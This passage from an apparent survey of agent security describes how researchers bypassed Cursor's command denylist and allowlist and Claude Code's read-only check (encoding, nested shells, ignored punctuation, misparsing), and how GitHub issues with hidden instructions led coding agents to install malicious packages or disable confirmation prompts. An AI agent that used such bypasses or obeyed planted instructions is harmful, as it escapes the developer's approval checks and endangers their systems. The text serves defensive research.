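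GPT-5-mini rejected snippets least often, yet the snippets it handled also caused the fewest harmful effects. Ba and colleagues suggest that it rewrote the code safely by treating the harmful logic as a bug to fix. If so, the model recognised the harm, and the benchmark's rejection rate did not capture this defence. A signature detector can flag a program but can't repair it. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the friendly invitation to fix the code may again be a cause, because it was roughly a request for a rewrite.

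Ba and colleagues also argue that more capable models can be easier to attack because they follow instructions more faithfully. Their example is that direct injection succeeded 70.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 67.5% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. These figures are for summaries. GPT-4o was slightly safer with descriptions and 25 points safer with snippets, so the argument depends on a small difference in one form of request.

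For agents vulnerable to descriptions, Ba and colleagues recommend using a classifier to check the intent of a request before the model writes any code. They also propose marking data from tools as untrusted so that it can't become executable code without approval.

### CIRCLE: requests that models rarely refuse

CIBER recorded enough rejections to compare, though their causes are uncertain. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025), another benchmark for code interpreters, recorded hardly any. It tested seven models from OpenAI and Google on requests that use up a machine's processor time, memory or disk space. The models ran code in interpreters hosted by the two companies, and another model, GPT-4.1, sorted the results into six categories.

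| Model | Refused | Offered a safer task | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 1.1% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 2.9% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 1.1% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 0.2% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 2.1% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
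| o4-mini | 7.1% | 1.4% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In the remaining cases, the model asked a question or wrote code that did not do what the request required. o4-mini refused most often but also completed by far the most tasks. The Gemini models often timed out, partly because Google limits running code to 30 seconds. This limit stopped many programs that the models had not refused to run.

CIRCLE has 60 direct requests and 1,200 indirect ones. Chua made the indirect requests by combining 60 tasks with 20 harmless-sounding introductions, such as a claim that the user is tuning a server. Chua concludes that these introductions substantially weaken the models' defences. Chua also reports that 25.0% of direct requests and 16.0% of indirect ones led to completed tasks, and that 6.7% of direct requests and 29.3% of indirect ones ended in timeouts.

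Chua presents these figures as a general comparison, but they belong to one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The detailed results for that model contain the same numbers, and weighting them by 60 and 1,200 requests gives its overall rates of 16.4% completed and about 28% timed out. The figures cannot be averages over all seven models, which completed about 36% of all tasks on average. Indirect requests make up 95% of the benchmark, so the seven-model average for them could not be as low as 16%.

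Gemini 2.0 Flash refused none of the direct requests, so refusals don't explain its resistance to them. In 68.3% of the direct cases, it wrote code that was wrong or too simple for the task, which would explain why so few of them timed out. o4-mini refused 7.4% of indirect requests, slightly more than its overall rate of 7.1%, so it must have refused direct requests less often.

Chua also reports a statistical test as evidence that the type of request strongly influences the outcome. The test gives a measure of association, Cramér's $V$, which depends on the chi-square statistic $\chi^2$, the number of results $N$, and $k$, which is one less than the number of rows or columns in the results table, whichever is smaller:

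$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N k}}$$

Running 1,260 requests on each of seven models gives 8,820 results. With the reported values of $\chi^2 = 3803.16$ and $V = 0.2937$, the formula gives $k = 5$. Comparing only two groups, direct and indirect, would give $k = 1$, so the test must have compared at least six groups, such as the different models. Its result may mostly reflect differences between the models.

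CIRCLE also can't test whether models refuse requests written in code more often than requests written in words, because all its requests are in words. Its direct and indirect tasks differ in more than the pretext. It does provide requests with few alarming features. One direct example asks the model to encode and decode random numbers repeatedly for 90 to 150 seconds. A defence that looked for the names of sensitive files or dangerous commands would find nothing in that request, and the low refusal rates are consistent with this.

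These results are equally consistent with models that judged the consequences correctly. Chua kept the requests within the usual limits of hosted interpreters (one or two gigabytes of memory and no network connection) so that they would carry little risk of real harm. A model that agrees to keep a sandbox busy for two minutes may have missed an attack or correctly judged the task harmless.

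## Command blocklists and poisoned bug reports in shipped coding agents

It is uncertain how much of a filter OpenCodeInterpreter had when Ba and colleagues tested it. Two widely used commercial products, Cursor and Claude Code, certainly had filters in 2025, because researchers bypassed them and the vendors issued fixes. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Both checked the text of a command to decide whether the agent could run it without the developer's approval. The command then went to a shell, the program that interprets commands typed at a terminal.

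### Cursor's forbidden commands

In Cursor's auto-run mode, the agent could run any command that did not match a denylist written by the user. If a command matched, Cursor stopped and asked for permission, so the denylist was a set of signatures.

Naamneh and Gold (2025), in *The Denylist Delusion*, described four ways for a compromised agent to run a listed command anyway:

1. It could encode the command, so that the forbidden name did not appear, and decode it at the last moment.
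2. It could pass the command to a second shell running inside the first.
3. It could write the command into a script file and run the file.
4. It could add punctuation that the shell discards before looking up the command.

Cursor at first replied that a careful user would also have blocked shells and the program that makes a file executable. That might have stopped the first two methods and hindered the third, but an agent can use the fourth to disguise any command added to the list. The shell discards the extra punctuation however often it is repeated, so every command has infinitely many spellings. A finite list of exact spellings can't cover them all, just as a byte signature can't cover every equivalent form of a virus.

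Naamneh and Gold work for Backslash Security, which sells a product for scanning what coding agents read, so they had a reason to stress the danger. But Cursor acknowledged the flaws and told them it would drop the denylist in version 1.3.

The list could also fail without an attacker. In the forum post *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a user of version 1.2.1 complained that the agent kept starting a development server using a program on the denylist. The agent had put a setting in front of the program's name, which is an ordinary way to write such a command. It may simply have chosen a form the list did not cover.

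### Cursor's permitted commands

Cursor 1.3 replaced the denylist for auto-run with an allowlist, a list of permitted commands, as Venom reported in *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. The developer now has to approve an unfamiliar command, which would have run under the denylist. An allowlist is therefore closer to specification-based detection than to misuse detection.

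However, Cursor still had to identify the commands in a line of text. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers could get past the allowlist in versions before 1.3 by nesting one command inside another. *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes a similar flaw in versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0, which attackers could exploit through a different feature of the shell. HiddenLayer rated its severity 9.8 out of 10.

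In both cases the line appeared to contain a permitted command, but the shell also ran another one. The allowlist had the right entries, but Cursor parsed the line incorrectly before checking it against them. Ptacek and Newsham's overlapping fragments also worked because a detector and its target interpreted the same input differently.

Another flaw, in Cursor, involved commands that users had reason to trust. A harmless-looking command can change an environment variable, a setting that one program passes to another, and so alter what a later command does. Researchers reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors* recommends treating commands built into the shell as security-sensitive and isolating environment variables.

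By then Cursor had begun to rely less on matching commands. *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor's announcement of the feature in version 2.0, describes a sandbox that stops commands from using the network or writing outside the project and a temporary folder. A reply in the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* explains that the sandbox is meant to replace the allowlist.

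In June 2026 Cursor introduced a mode called Auto-review, which is now the default. Commands on the allowlist run immediately, others run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier determines how to handle the rest, according to codepipelines.pages.dev's *Cursor Adds Auto-Review Run Mode* (2026). Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to Cursor's documentation, reports that Cursor now describes the allowlist and the classifier as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

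### Claude Code's read-only check

Claude Code had a different rule. It checked whether a command was read-only, meaning that it would look at files without changing anything, and did not ask for approval if so. RyotaK, an engineer at the security company GMO Flatt Security, began investigating after Claude Code ran a command without asking. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, groups the resulting flaws by cause:

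| Cause | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The check failed to filter out dangerous arguments | 3 |
| Git, a program that tracks versions of code, accepts ambiguous arguments | 1 |
| The text editor sed has a command of its own that runs other programs | 1 |
| The arguments had more than one interpretation | 2 |
| The shell expanded a chain of variables into a new command | 1 |

Some of these are parsing errors. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the advisory for this disclosure, attributes it to Claude Code misparsing the shell's word separators and abbreviated options. Others would remain even with perfect parsing. For example, a check can correctly identify sed but wrongly treat it as a harmless text tool, even though sed can start other programs. Anyone who writes a list of safe commands therefore has to know everything each command can do with every possible argument.

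Anthropic fixed the flaws with version 1.0.93 of Claude Code, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), and most users received the fix automatically. To exploit the flaws reliably, an attacker first had to get text into the material Claude Code was reading.

Two other advisories from the same months show that developers who permit only known commands still need to understand what those commands can do. In August 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reported that Claude Code's list of safe commands was too broad, which let an attacker read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. In November, OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) reported another error in parsing sed commands, which let an attacker write files anywhere on the machine.

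Claude Code users can also write their own rules to forbid particular commands. Adversa AI, another security company, found that Claude Code did not check these rules when a command had more than a certain number of parts. Instead it asked the user for approval, without showing that a rule forbade part of the command. The limit was reasonable for people, who rarely type such long commands, but an agent following malicious instructions can easily write one. Attackers could exploit this flaw less directly than the others, because the user still had to approve the command.

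Attackers can deliver those malicious instructions in a bug report. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, anyone can usually file an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test of an assistant that read such issues and had access to a terminal. The testers hid instructions in a part of the issue that does not appear on the displayed page, so a human reviewer would miss them. The assistant's developers had blocked one option of a file-search program because it runs other commands, but they had not blocked another option that does much the same.

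The damage can spread beyond one machine. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) described a flaw in Claude Code's automated GitHub workflow that could let a single issue compromise any project using the workflow, including Anthropic's own. Attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations involved.

### Syntax filters in 2026

Developers of research agents still use syntax filters. Their papers are often frank about the limits.

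*SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent that writes code to reason about space, has a filter that rejects file access, network access and functions that run text as code. It also runs a second search for suspicious text because some patterns may evade the first check. When the filter rejects a program, it returns an error message so that the agent can revise the code. This helps the agent correct mistakes, but if the agent is following an attacker's instructions, each error message also helps it find a version that passes, much as Christodorescu and Jha located a scanner's signatures by querying it repeatedly.

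The drug-information agent in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) may import only four standard Python modules. Its filter rejects fewer than 1% of the programs the agent writes, so the restriction rarely interferes with ordinary use. But according to the paper, an attacker could in principle start from a permitted object and follow Python's internal links to the process outside, so the agent also runs the code in a sandbox.

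*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that there is no attacker. Its filter is meant to stop a program-writing model from accidentally reading data or breaking the experiment's rules. A list can work well for that purpose because accidental violations aren't written to get around it.

The scientific agent OpenAI4S comes closest to the textbook definition of misuse detection. By default, its code check refuses code that matches clear attack signatures and allows everything else (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *OpenAI4S*, 2026). Users can turn on a language model to judge code that the signatures can't classify, but that code still runs if the model is unavailable.

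Such lists are also hard to maintain, because each addition to a language like JavaScript can introduce syntax that the list does not cover. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) reports three rounds of attacks on n8n, a workflow automation tool that tried to block dangerous kinds of JavaScript syntax. One attack escaped while n8n was still rewriting the code, so nine protections intended for the running program never took effect.

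*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested 74 attacks by a compromised coding agent, all of which succeeded without a defence. An allowlist that checked file paths, programs and network hosts blocked eight, which suggests that a list may add little protection. The attacks it missed included some that referred to a protected file by a different name. The researchers chose the attacks to test their own alternative to the allowlist, so the proportion blocked would not apply to attacks in general.

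Better parsing could prevent some of these failures, but it would not help with malicious code that does nothing unusual. *SkillsMetric* (2026) studied scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The scanners worked well when an attack left structural traces, such as a suspicious combination of imports, but failed when an attacker used normal code for an abnormal purpose.

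### Malicious requests that look like routine work

Suppose someone files an issue saying that a program fails because a package is missing, and asks the agent to install it. Developers install packages every day, and the command to install a malicious package differs from the command to install a safe one only in the package's name, which an attacker can choose to fit the project. A blocklist that forbade installation would stop much legitimate work, and a list of malicious packages would miss any that nobody had identified yet.

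Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested requests of this kind in *IssueTrojanBench*. They made 696 malicious versions of six genuine issues from two Python projects, SymPy and Requests, and gave each version to six combinations of agent and model. The agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs (66.5%).

The results varied greatly with the type of attack, as Vaughan shows in a summary also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026):

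| What the issue led the agent to do | Disguise | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | A dependency with a plausible name | 96.6% |
| Turn off the agent's confirmation prompts | A change to a configuration file | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that can run later | A validation tool | 59.8% |
| Start an excessive number of threads | A diagnostic script | 24.9% |

Package installation had the highest success rate, and its requests contain the least evidence of harm because the danger is inside a package the agent has not read. Even a model that understood the request perfectly would need to check who published the package or whether the project really depends on it. By contrast, a script that starts a huge number of threads contains the whole harmful operation.

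Visibility can't explain the whole pattern. A change that turns off confirmation prompts is easy to see, yet agents made it in most cases. Perhaps they treated the issue as part of their instructions because the developer had asked them to resolve it. If so, they failed to judge whose instructions to follow, and recognising harmful operations more accurately would only partly correct that.

The researchers also mixed languages in the issues, varied the capitalization, shrank the text and moved the malicious part. None of these changes affected how often agents complied. If refusals had depended on particular strings, at least the change of language should have made a difference. The models may still have been matching on the requested action, which stayed the same.

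Attacks succeeded 72.2% of the time whether the malicious text appeared in issues, comments, PDFs, websites or source code. The success rate was only 16.7% when the text was attached to images as a description. Vaughan suggests that the agents lost part of the message when they processed the images.

Almost all the protection came from the models. Of the 1,400 attacks that failed, models explicitly refused 1,160 and rejected the other 240 as coming from an untrusted source. The agent programs blocked none. The success rates support this. Attacks succeeded in 84.8% of runs with GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% with GPT-5.4 and 41.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. By agent program, the rates were 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code.

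Cursor looks safer than Codex Desktop, but the totals imply that Cursor ran all three models while Codex Desktop ran only the two from OpenAI. Sonnet 4.6 accounts for the difference. If $x$ is Cursor's average success rate with the two OpenAI models, then

$$\frac{2x + 41.1}{3} = 66.5, \qquad x = 79.2$$

This matches the rate for Codex Desktop. Changing the agent program had no measurable effect on the average, while changing the model nearly halved it. Singh and colleagues say Sonnet 4.6 is more selective and mainly blocks actions with serious consequences.

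That result may not hold for other attacks. Vaughan cites Bagmar and Saraf's study of malicious setup instructions, in which the same model caught an attack in one agent program but installed the malicious package in another. IssueTrojanBench also can't establish how often real issues would fool an agent. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* points out that the benchmark's thousands of runs all come from six issues in two projects and use one developer prompt.

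Searching for suspicious issues by looking for hidden text addressed to AI agents would probably cause many false alarms. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a survey of such text on GitHub, found 43 attacks, most of which tried to steal an agent's secrets or make it do something for the attacker. It also found 345 defensive uses, such as a hidden note asking any agent that fills in a form to identify itself. A detector that flagged both groups would raise about eight false alarms for every attack it caught, even before counting the projects that use hidden text to coordinate their own agents.

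### When the honest user's wording changes

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, held the malicious code constant and varied the honest developer's request, which an attacker does not control. Their benchmark, CIPR, uses 20 real projects with added code that sends a secret to an outside server. The agent had to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. Each task had a clear request and three vaguer ones, which were chatty, very short, or full of typos. The researchers also varied the agent's extra instructions, for a total of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4.

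| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

In three of the tasks (all except setup), the malicious code was among the project's test files. But the attack succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. Zhu and colleagues explain that fixing a bug involves more selective reading and editing, so the agent is less likely to run the poisoned file. A low success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent noticed the malicious code.

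Agents warned the user more often when setting up a project than when running tests. They read the poisoned file in most runs of each task, and when they did, the warning rate was 35.7% during setup and 11.3% during testing. The researchers think the agent inspects a configuration file as something that could be wrong, but treats a test file as something it has been told to run. The two tasks also used different files, so either the task or the file could have caused the gap.

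Vague wording had a much smaller effect, with very short requests reducing the attack's success rate from 24.2% to 19.4%. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations. In their main results, they suggest that an agent with little guidance explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the malicious file. In a case study, they find that the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before reaching the malicious code. The second explanation fits the data better, because agents given short requests neither read the poisoned file more often nor raised more warnings.

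Even this effect is uncertain. The overall test for differences between styles gave $p = 0.048$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had also tried 15 candidate styles on part of the same benchmark and kept the three vague ones that differed most from the clear request, which tends to exaggerate differences. Typos in requests seemed to make attacks slightly more successful, but this was not statistically significant.

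Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. The warnings often came after the malicious code had run.

Since CIPR varies what the honest user wrote, it does not test whether an attacker benefits from describing a harmful operation in words.

### What pattern rules add to a model

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, allows a more direct comparison between a model's judgement and a list of patterns. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested it against 47 attacks with each of six models, then repeated the tests with an added defence that checks every action before it runs. The defence combines an allowlist, dozens of patterns for known attacks, a judge of intent that can itself be rule-based, and restrictions on risky tools. Actions it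 flags as risky need human approval.

| Model | Attacks blocked without the added defence | Further attacks blocked with it | Attacks still not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 2 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 1 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 1 | 38 |

Across all six models, the added defence caught 18 of the 156 attacks that had got through, or about 12%. It helped least with the models that had let the most attacks through. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, had missed 39 attacks, and the defence stopped only one of them.

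Shan and colleagues acknowledge that patterns miss new variants of an attack, as well as attacks split into steps that each look harmless. Their defence judged each action separately. It also had trouble with links inside the permitted folder that point to files outside it, because the command contains only the link's name.

Encoding hides a command from pattern matching, as it hid commands from Cursor's denylist. DeepSeek ran all three encoded attacks, both with and without the added defence, but Claude and Qwen could decode such commands and recognise what they would do. A detector that only compares surface strings can't do this, so at least some of these two models' refusals must depend on something closer to the command's effect.

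The study is small, and some of its cases are debatable. Only three attacks tested whether the agent would leave its permitted folder, and models blocked them 17% of the time on average. One was a direct request to read a system log. An administrator might have a good reason to ask for that, so a model that complied may have judged the request sensibly without knowing that the log was outside its permitted folder.

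### Explicit and disguised requests in newer models

These studies do not establish whether the gap between explicit and disguised requests has narrowed. Measuring it would require giving successive models the same harmful operation in both forms, as RedCode and CIBER did with older models. IssueTrojanBench contains only disguised requests, on which GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe actions was 11 percentage points lower than GPT-5.3 Codex's. The gap could still have widened if GPT-5.4 improved more on explicit requests. GPT-5.5 did not clearly continue the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues tested it in Codex, it was among the most vulnerable configurations, along with GPT-5.4.

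The kind of disguise seems to matter more than the amount. Translating or rearranging an issue did not help attackers in IssueTrojanBench, and encoding a command did not reliably fool the strongest models in OpenClaw. Presenting a harmful action as a normal part of the job worked much better.

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind of disguise on a larger scale in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*. They produced about 2,200 requests for code that would enable cyberattacks, with every explicit statement of harmful intent removed, and gave them to nine agents. Checking each step as the agent worked caught considerably more attacks than relying on the model to refuse the original request, though it still missed some.

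The researchers then asked the models to imagine the steps they would take, and the likely consequences, before acting. This recovered a meaningful part of the improvement without running any code. Evidently the models could recognise some of the harm but had not done so when they first read the request.

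## Classifiers that read prompts for malicious meaning

A word list misses any attack that avoids the listed words. The usual remedy is a second model that reads incoming text and judges its meaning before the agent acts on it. In 2005, semantics-aware malware detectors similarly began to compare programs by what they do. Most of these second models look for prompt injection. Some developers train a small classifier on labelled attacks, some compare new text with stored attacks, and others give a language model written rules.

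### Learning from labelled attacks

A prompt-injection classifier is a small language model that outputs a score instead of text. Its developers collect thousands of texts, label each one harmless or malicious, and adjust the model until its scores match the labels. The operator then picks a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. Munirathinam gives Meta's Prompt Guard 2 as a typical example. It comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained a similar classifier, which they later renamed PIGuard, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers often use, such as spreadsheet files, were rare in these datasets, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more injections in 17 formats.

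Such a classifier learns from known attacks, so it is close to misuse detection, but it can recognise paraphrases that a word list would miss. To measure how much this helps, Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, built an application for asking questions about documents. They wrote 11,000 prompts that made it reveal its developer's instructions and added 1,000 harmless prompts. The table compares three open-source detection packages. Two of them, Vigil and LLM Guard, ran the same classifier from the company Protect AI with different settings.

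| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns (Rebuff) | 33% | 0% |
| Classifier, strictest threshold (Vigil) | 96.8% | 1.4% |
| Classifier, default threshold (Vigil) | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Classifier (LLM Guard) | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked to score the prompt (Rebuff) | 86.8% | 2.1% |

Vigil also has word-pattern rules, which caught 24.8% of the attacks. The rules covered only one style of attack, which appeared undisguised in three of the 11 groups of prompts, so they could have caught 27% at most. They fell short of that because some prompts used a synonym that the rules didn't include.

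Even the classifier's lowest false positive rate is high if attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. By Bayes' formula, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.968}{0.001 \times 0.968 + 0.999 \times 0.014} \approx 6\%$$

### Harmless sentences with alarming words

A classifier can also learn to flag particular words, as a word list does. If a word is common in the attacks and rare in the harmless texts, the classifier can score well in training by reacting to that word alone. Li and Liu found that Protect AI's classifier put extreme weight on the word "ignore" in a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, and classified the question as an injection.

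To measure this problem, they built a test called NotInject. They ranked words by how common they were in harmless texts and in attacks, then computed for each word $w$

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

where $R_b$ is its rank in the harmless texts and $R_m$ its rank in the attacks. A large difference marks a word that is much more typical of attacks. After a language model and three people with security expertise had removed irrelevant words, 113 remained. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of them.

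| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta, 2024) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, caught nearly every attack mainly because it flagged nearly everything. Protect AI's classifier flagged harmless text three times as often when it contained the chosen words, as one would expect from a hidden word list. It also caught fewer than half of these attacks, although it had caught at least 96.8% of Gakh and Bahsi's, so a detection rate on one collection of attacks is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another.

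PIGuard did better because Li and Liu looked for the words that triggered false alarms and trained against them. They gave the classifier every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these words and retrained the classifier from scratch with these added. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly. The test favours PIGuard, though, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the extra training texts, combining one to three trigger words in each.

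When Li and Liu added their 435 new injections at an earlier step in the training, the share of attacks the classifier caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but its false alarm rate on NotInject also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%. Training on more attacks had made the classifier more likely to flag harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks.

### Paraphrases of stored attacks

A similarity detector makes no secret of its list. It converts each stored attack into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with new text and compares the two, usually by the angle between them:

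$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

If any stored attack is similar enough, the detector raises an alarm. This is misuse detection with a looser kind of match.

Munirathinam tried a different kind of loose match, based on how biologists compare proteins. They line up the proteins' building blocks and allow for substitutions and insertions. Munirathinam's detector lines up a prompt's words with 187 stored attack phrases in the same way. An exact match adds 3 points, a listed synonym adds 2, and an unrelated or extra word subtracts 1. For example, if the stored phrase were "close the front door", the text "shut the heavy front gate" would score 2 + 3 − 1 + 3 + 2 = 9. That is 75% of the 12 points for an exact match, which is above the detector's 60% threshold.

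On a public test set with 60 attacks, most of them paraphrased, Munirathinam's word patterns caught one. Adding the alignment detector raised this to 14, with no false alarms on 56 harmless texts, but 46 attacks still got through. On NotInject, adding the detector increased the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

The alignment detector is one of seven techniques that Munirathinam proposes borrowing from other fields. Another, from forensic linguistics, is closer to anomaly detection. A document with a planted instruction has two authors, so the detector compares neighbouring passages on features such as sentence length and flags abrupt changes of style, using the rest of the document as its baseline. Combined with word patterns, it caught all 30 attacks in a test set that Munirathinam built with this detector in mind. On its own, it caught none of 30 other attacks in which the planted text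 matched the tone of its surroundings. Matching the tone had much the same effect as a mimicry attack, but in prose instead of system calls.

A technique from materials science counts near misses, which are prompts that score just below the detector's threshold. An attacker may send many of these while looking for one that passes, much as metal can fail after many small loads that it would survive individually. The detector lowers its threshold for anyone who does this. However, an attacker who tests prompts on a private copy of the software would leave no near misses to count.

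### A language model with written rules

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, gave a language model written rules and had it explain its verdicts. Their system waits until the agent is about to act, then looks for the parts of the input that most influenced the action. It uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly it draws on each token (a word or part of one). If $a_i$ is the average attention that the action pays to token $i$, a window of $n$ tokens gets the score

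$$S(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} a_{i+k}$$

The system takes three high-scoring windows of ten tokens and some of the text around them. It passes these passages to the second model along with the user's task, the planned action and the rules.

Ten rules describe injections, such as requests for secrets, fake system messages and requests that go beyond the user's task. Other rules describe exceptions. For example, instructions in an email from Alice do not count as an injection if the user has asked the agent to read that email.

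Most of the rules resemble signatures that describe meaning. The rule about going beyond the task is closer to specification-based detection, because the user's request defines what is allowed. A classifier that receives only the suspicious text can't apply such a rule.

Wang and colleagues compared the system with classifiers on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email, and WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web.

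| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success rate | AgentDojo: normal tasks completed | WASP: attack success rate | WASP: normal steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 73% | 31% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 13% | 40% | 26% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 6–8% | 71% | 13% | 8% |
| AgentWatcher | 0–1% | 71% | 2% | 99% |

PIGuard nearly disabled the web agent, presumably by flagging harmless pages. Attackers who planted direct instructions in long government reports succeeded 86% of the time with no defence, 80% with PIGuard and 6% with AgentWatcher. The success rate with AgentWatcher was the same when its rule-reading model received the whole report, so most of the reduction there came from that model, not from the selection of passages.

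This judgement is slow. Each check took about 8 seconds, whereas Li and Liu measured about 15 milliseconds for PIGuard. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that users list the risky actions and run the check only for those. That brings back the weakness of a blocklist, since an attack that uses an unlisted action would not be checked.

AgentWatcher also raises false alarms that better reading alone might not prevent. In one test, the user wanted a pencil set. The agent also came across a genuine email in which Alice asked for a replacement light bulb and gave a username and password so that the agent could pay from her account. AgentWatcher flagged the email as an injection, and an attacker could have written the same message.

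### Planted instructions and harmful requests

An injection detector looks for instructions from the wrong party, which is a different task from recognising a harmful operation. In CIBER's direct tests, the harmful request was the user's own message, so there was no planted instruction to find. The difference also shows in Munirathinam's results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts, where word patterns flagged 25.0% of the harmful requests and 31.8% of the harmless ones. Adding the alignment and style detectors changed neither figure.

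These tests therefore don't establish whether a classifier would close the gap between code and words. Little research addresses that question. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of language-model agents and found that only 3.5% concerned code execution.

### Attackers who study the detector

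A fixed test set can't show how well a defence would hold up against an attacker who has studied it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Among the classifiers, the rate was above 90% for Protect AI's model, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% for PIGuard. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people defeated the defences in all 40 challenges.

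The automated attacker had a large computing budget and received the classifier's score after each attempt. Many real attackers have neither, although anyone can download an open-source classifier and query it privately. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could fail, not how much effort this would take. They also found that many successful attack texts looked harmless, so a classifier could not flag them without raising many more false alarms. Stricter system-call profiles had the same trade-off.

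In known-answer detection, the defender asks a model to repeat a secret string and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the model does not return the string, it has presumably obeyed an instruction in the text. The aim is to detect attacks without learning what they look like. DataSentinel, one such detector, uses a model fine-tuned to be especially likely to obey instructions in the suspect text.

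Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that DataSentinel caught every standard attack in their tests with almost no false alarms. It missed 87% to 99% of adaptive attacks for six of the seven tasks that attackers tried to inject, and 46.5% for the other. The weakness is part of the design because the method depends on the model obeying the suspicious text, which lets whoever wrote that text influence the verdict.

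Choudhary and colleagues add that the model missed at most 11.7% of the same attacks before fine-tuning, and they conclude that fine-tuning made detection less robust. But the original model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts, so it would have been useless as a detector.

Tests of the newer detectors have been weaker. Munirathinam's alignment detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam used knowledge of how it works to rewrite them. AgentWatcher held adaptive attacks to a success rate of 9% or less, compared with 21% to 60% without a defence. But its designers chose those attacks, and they acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks remain very difficult to resist.

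### Whether layers help

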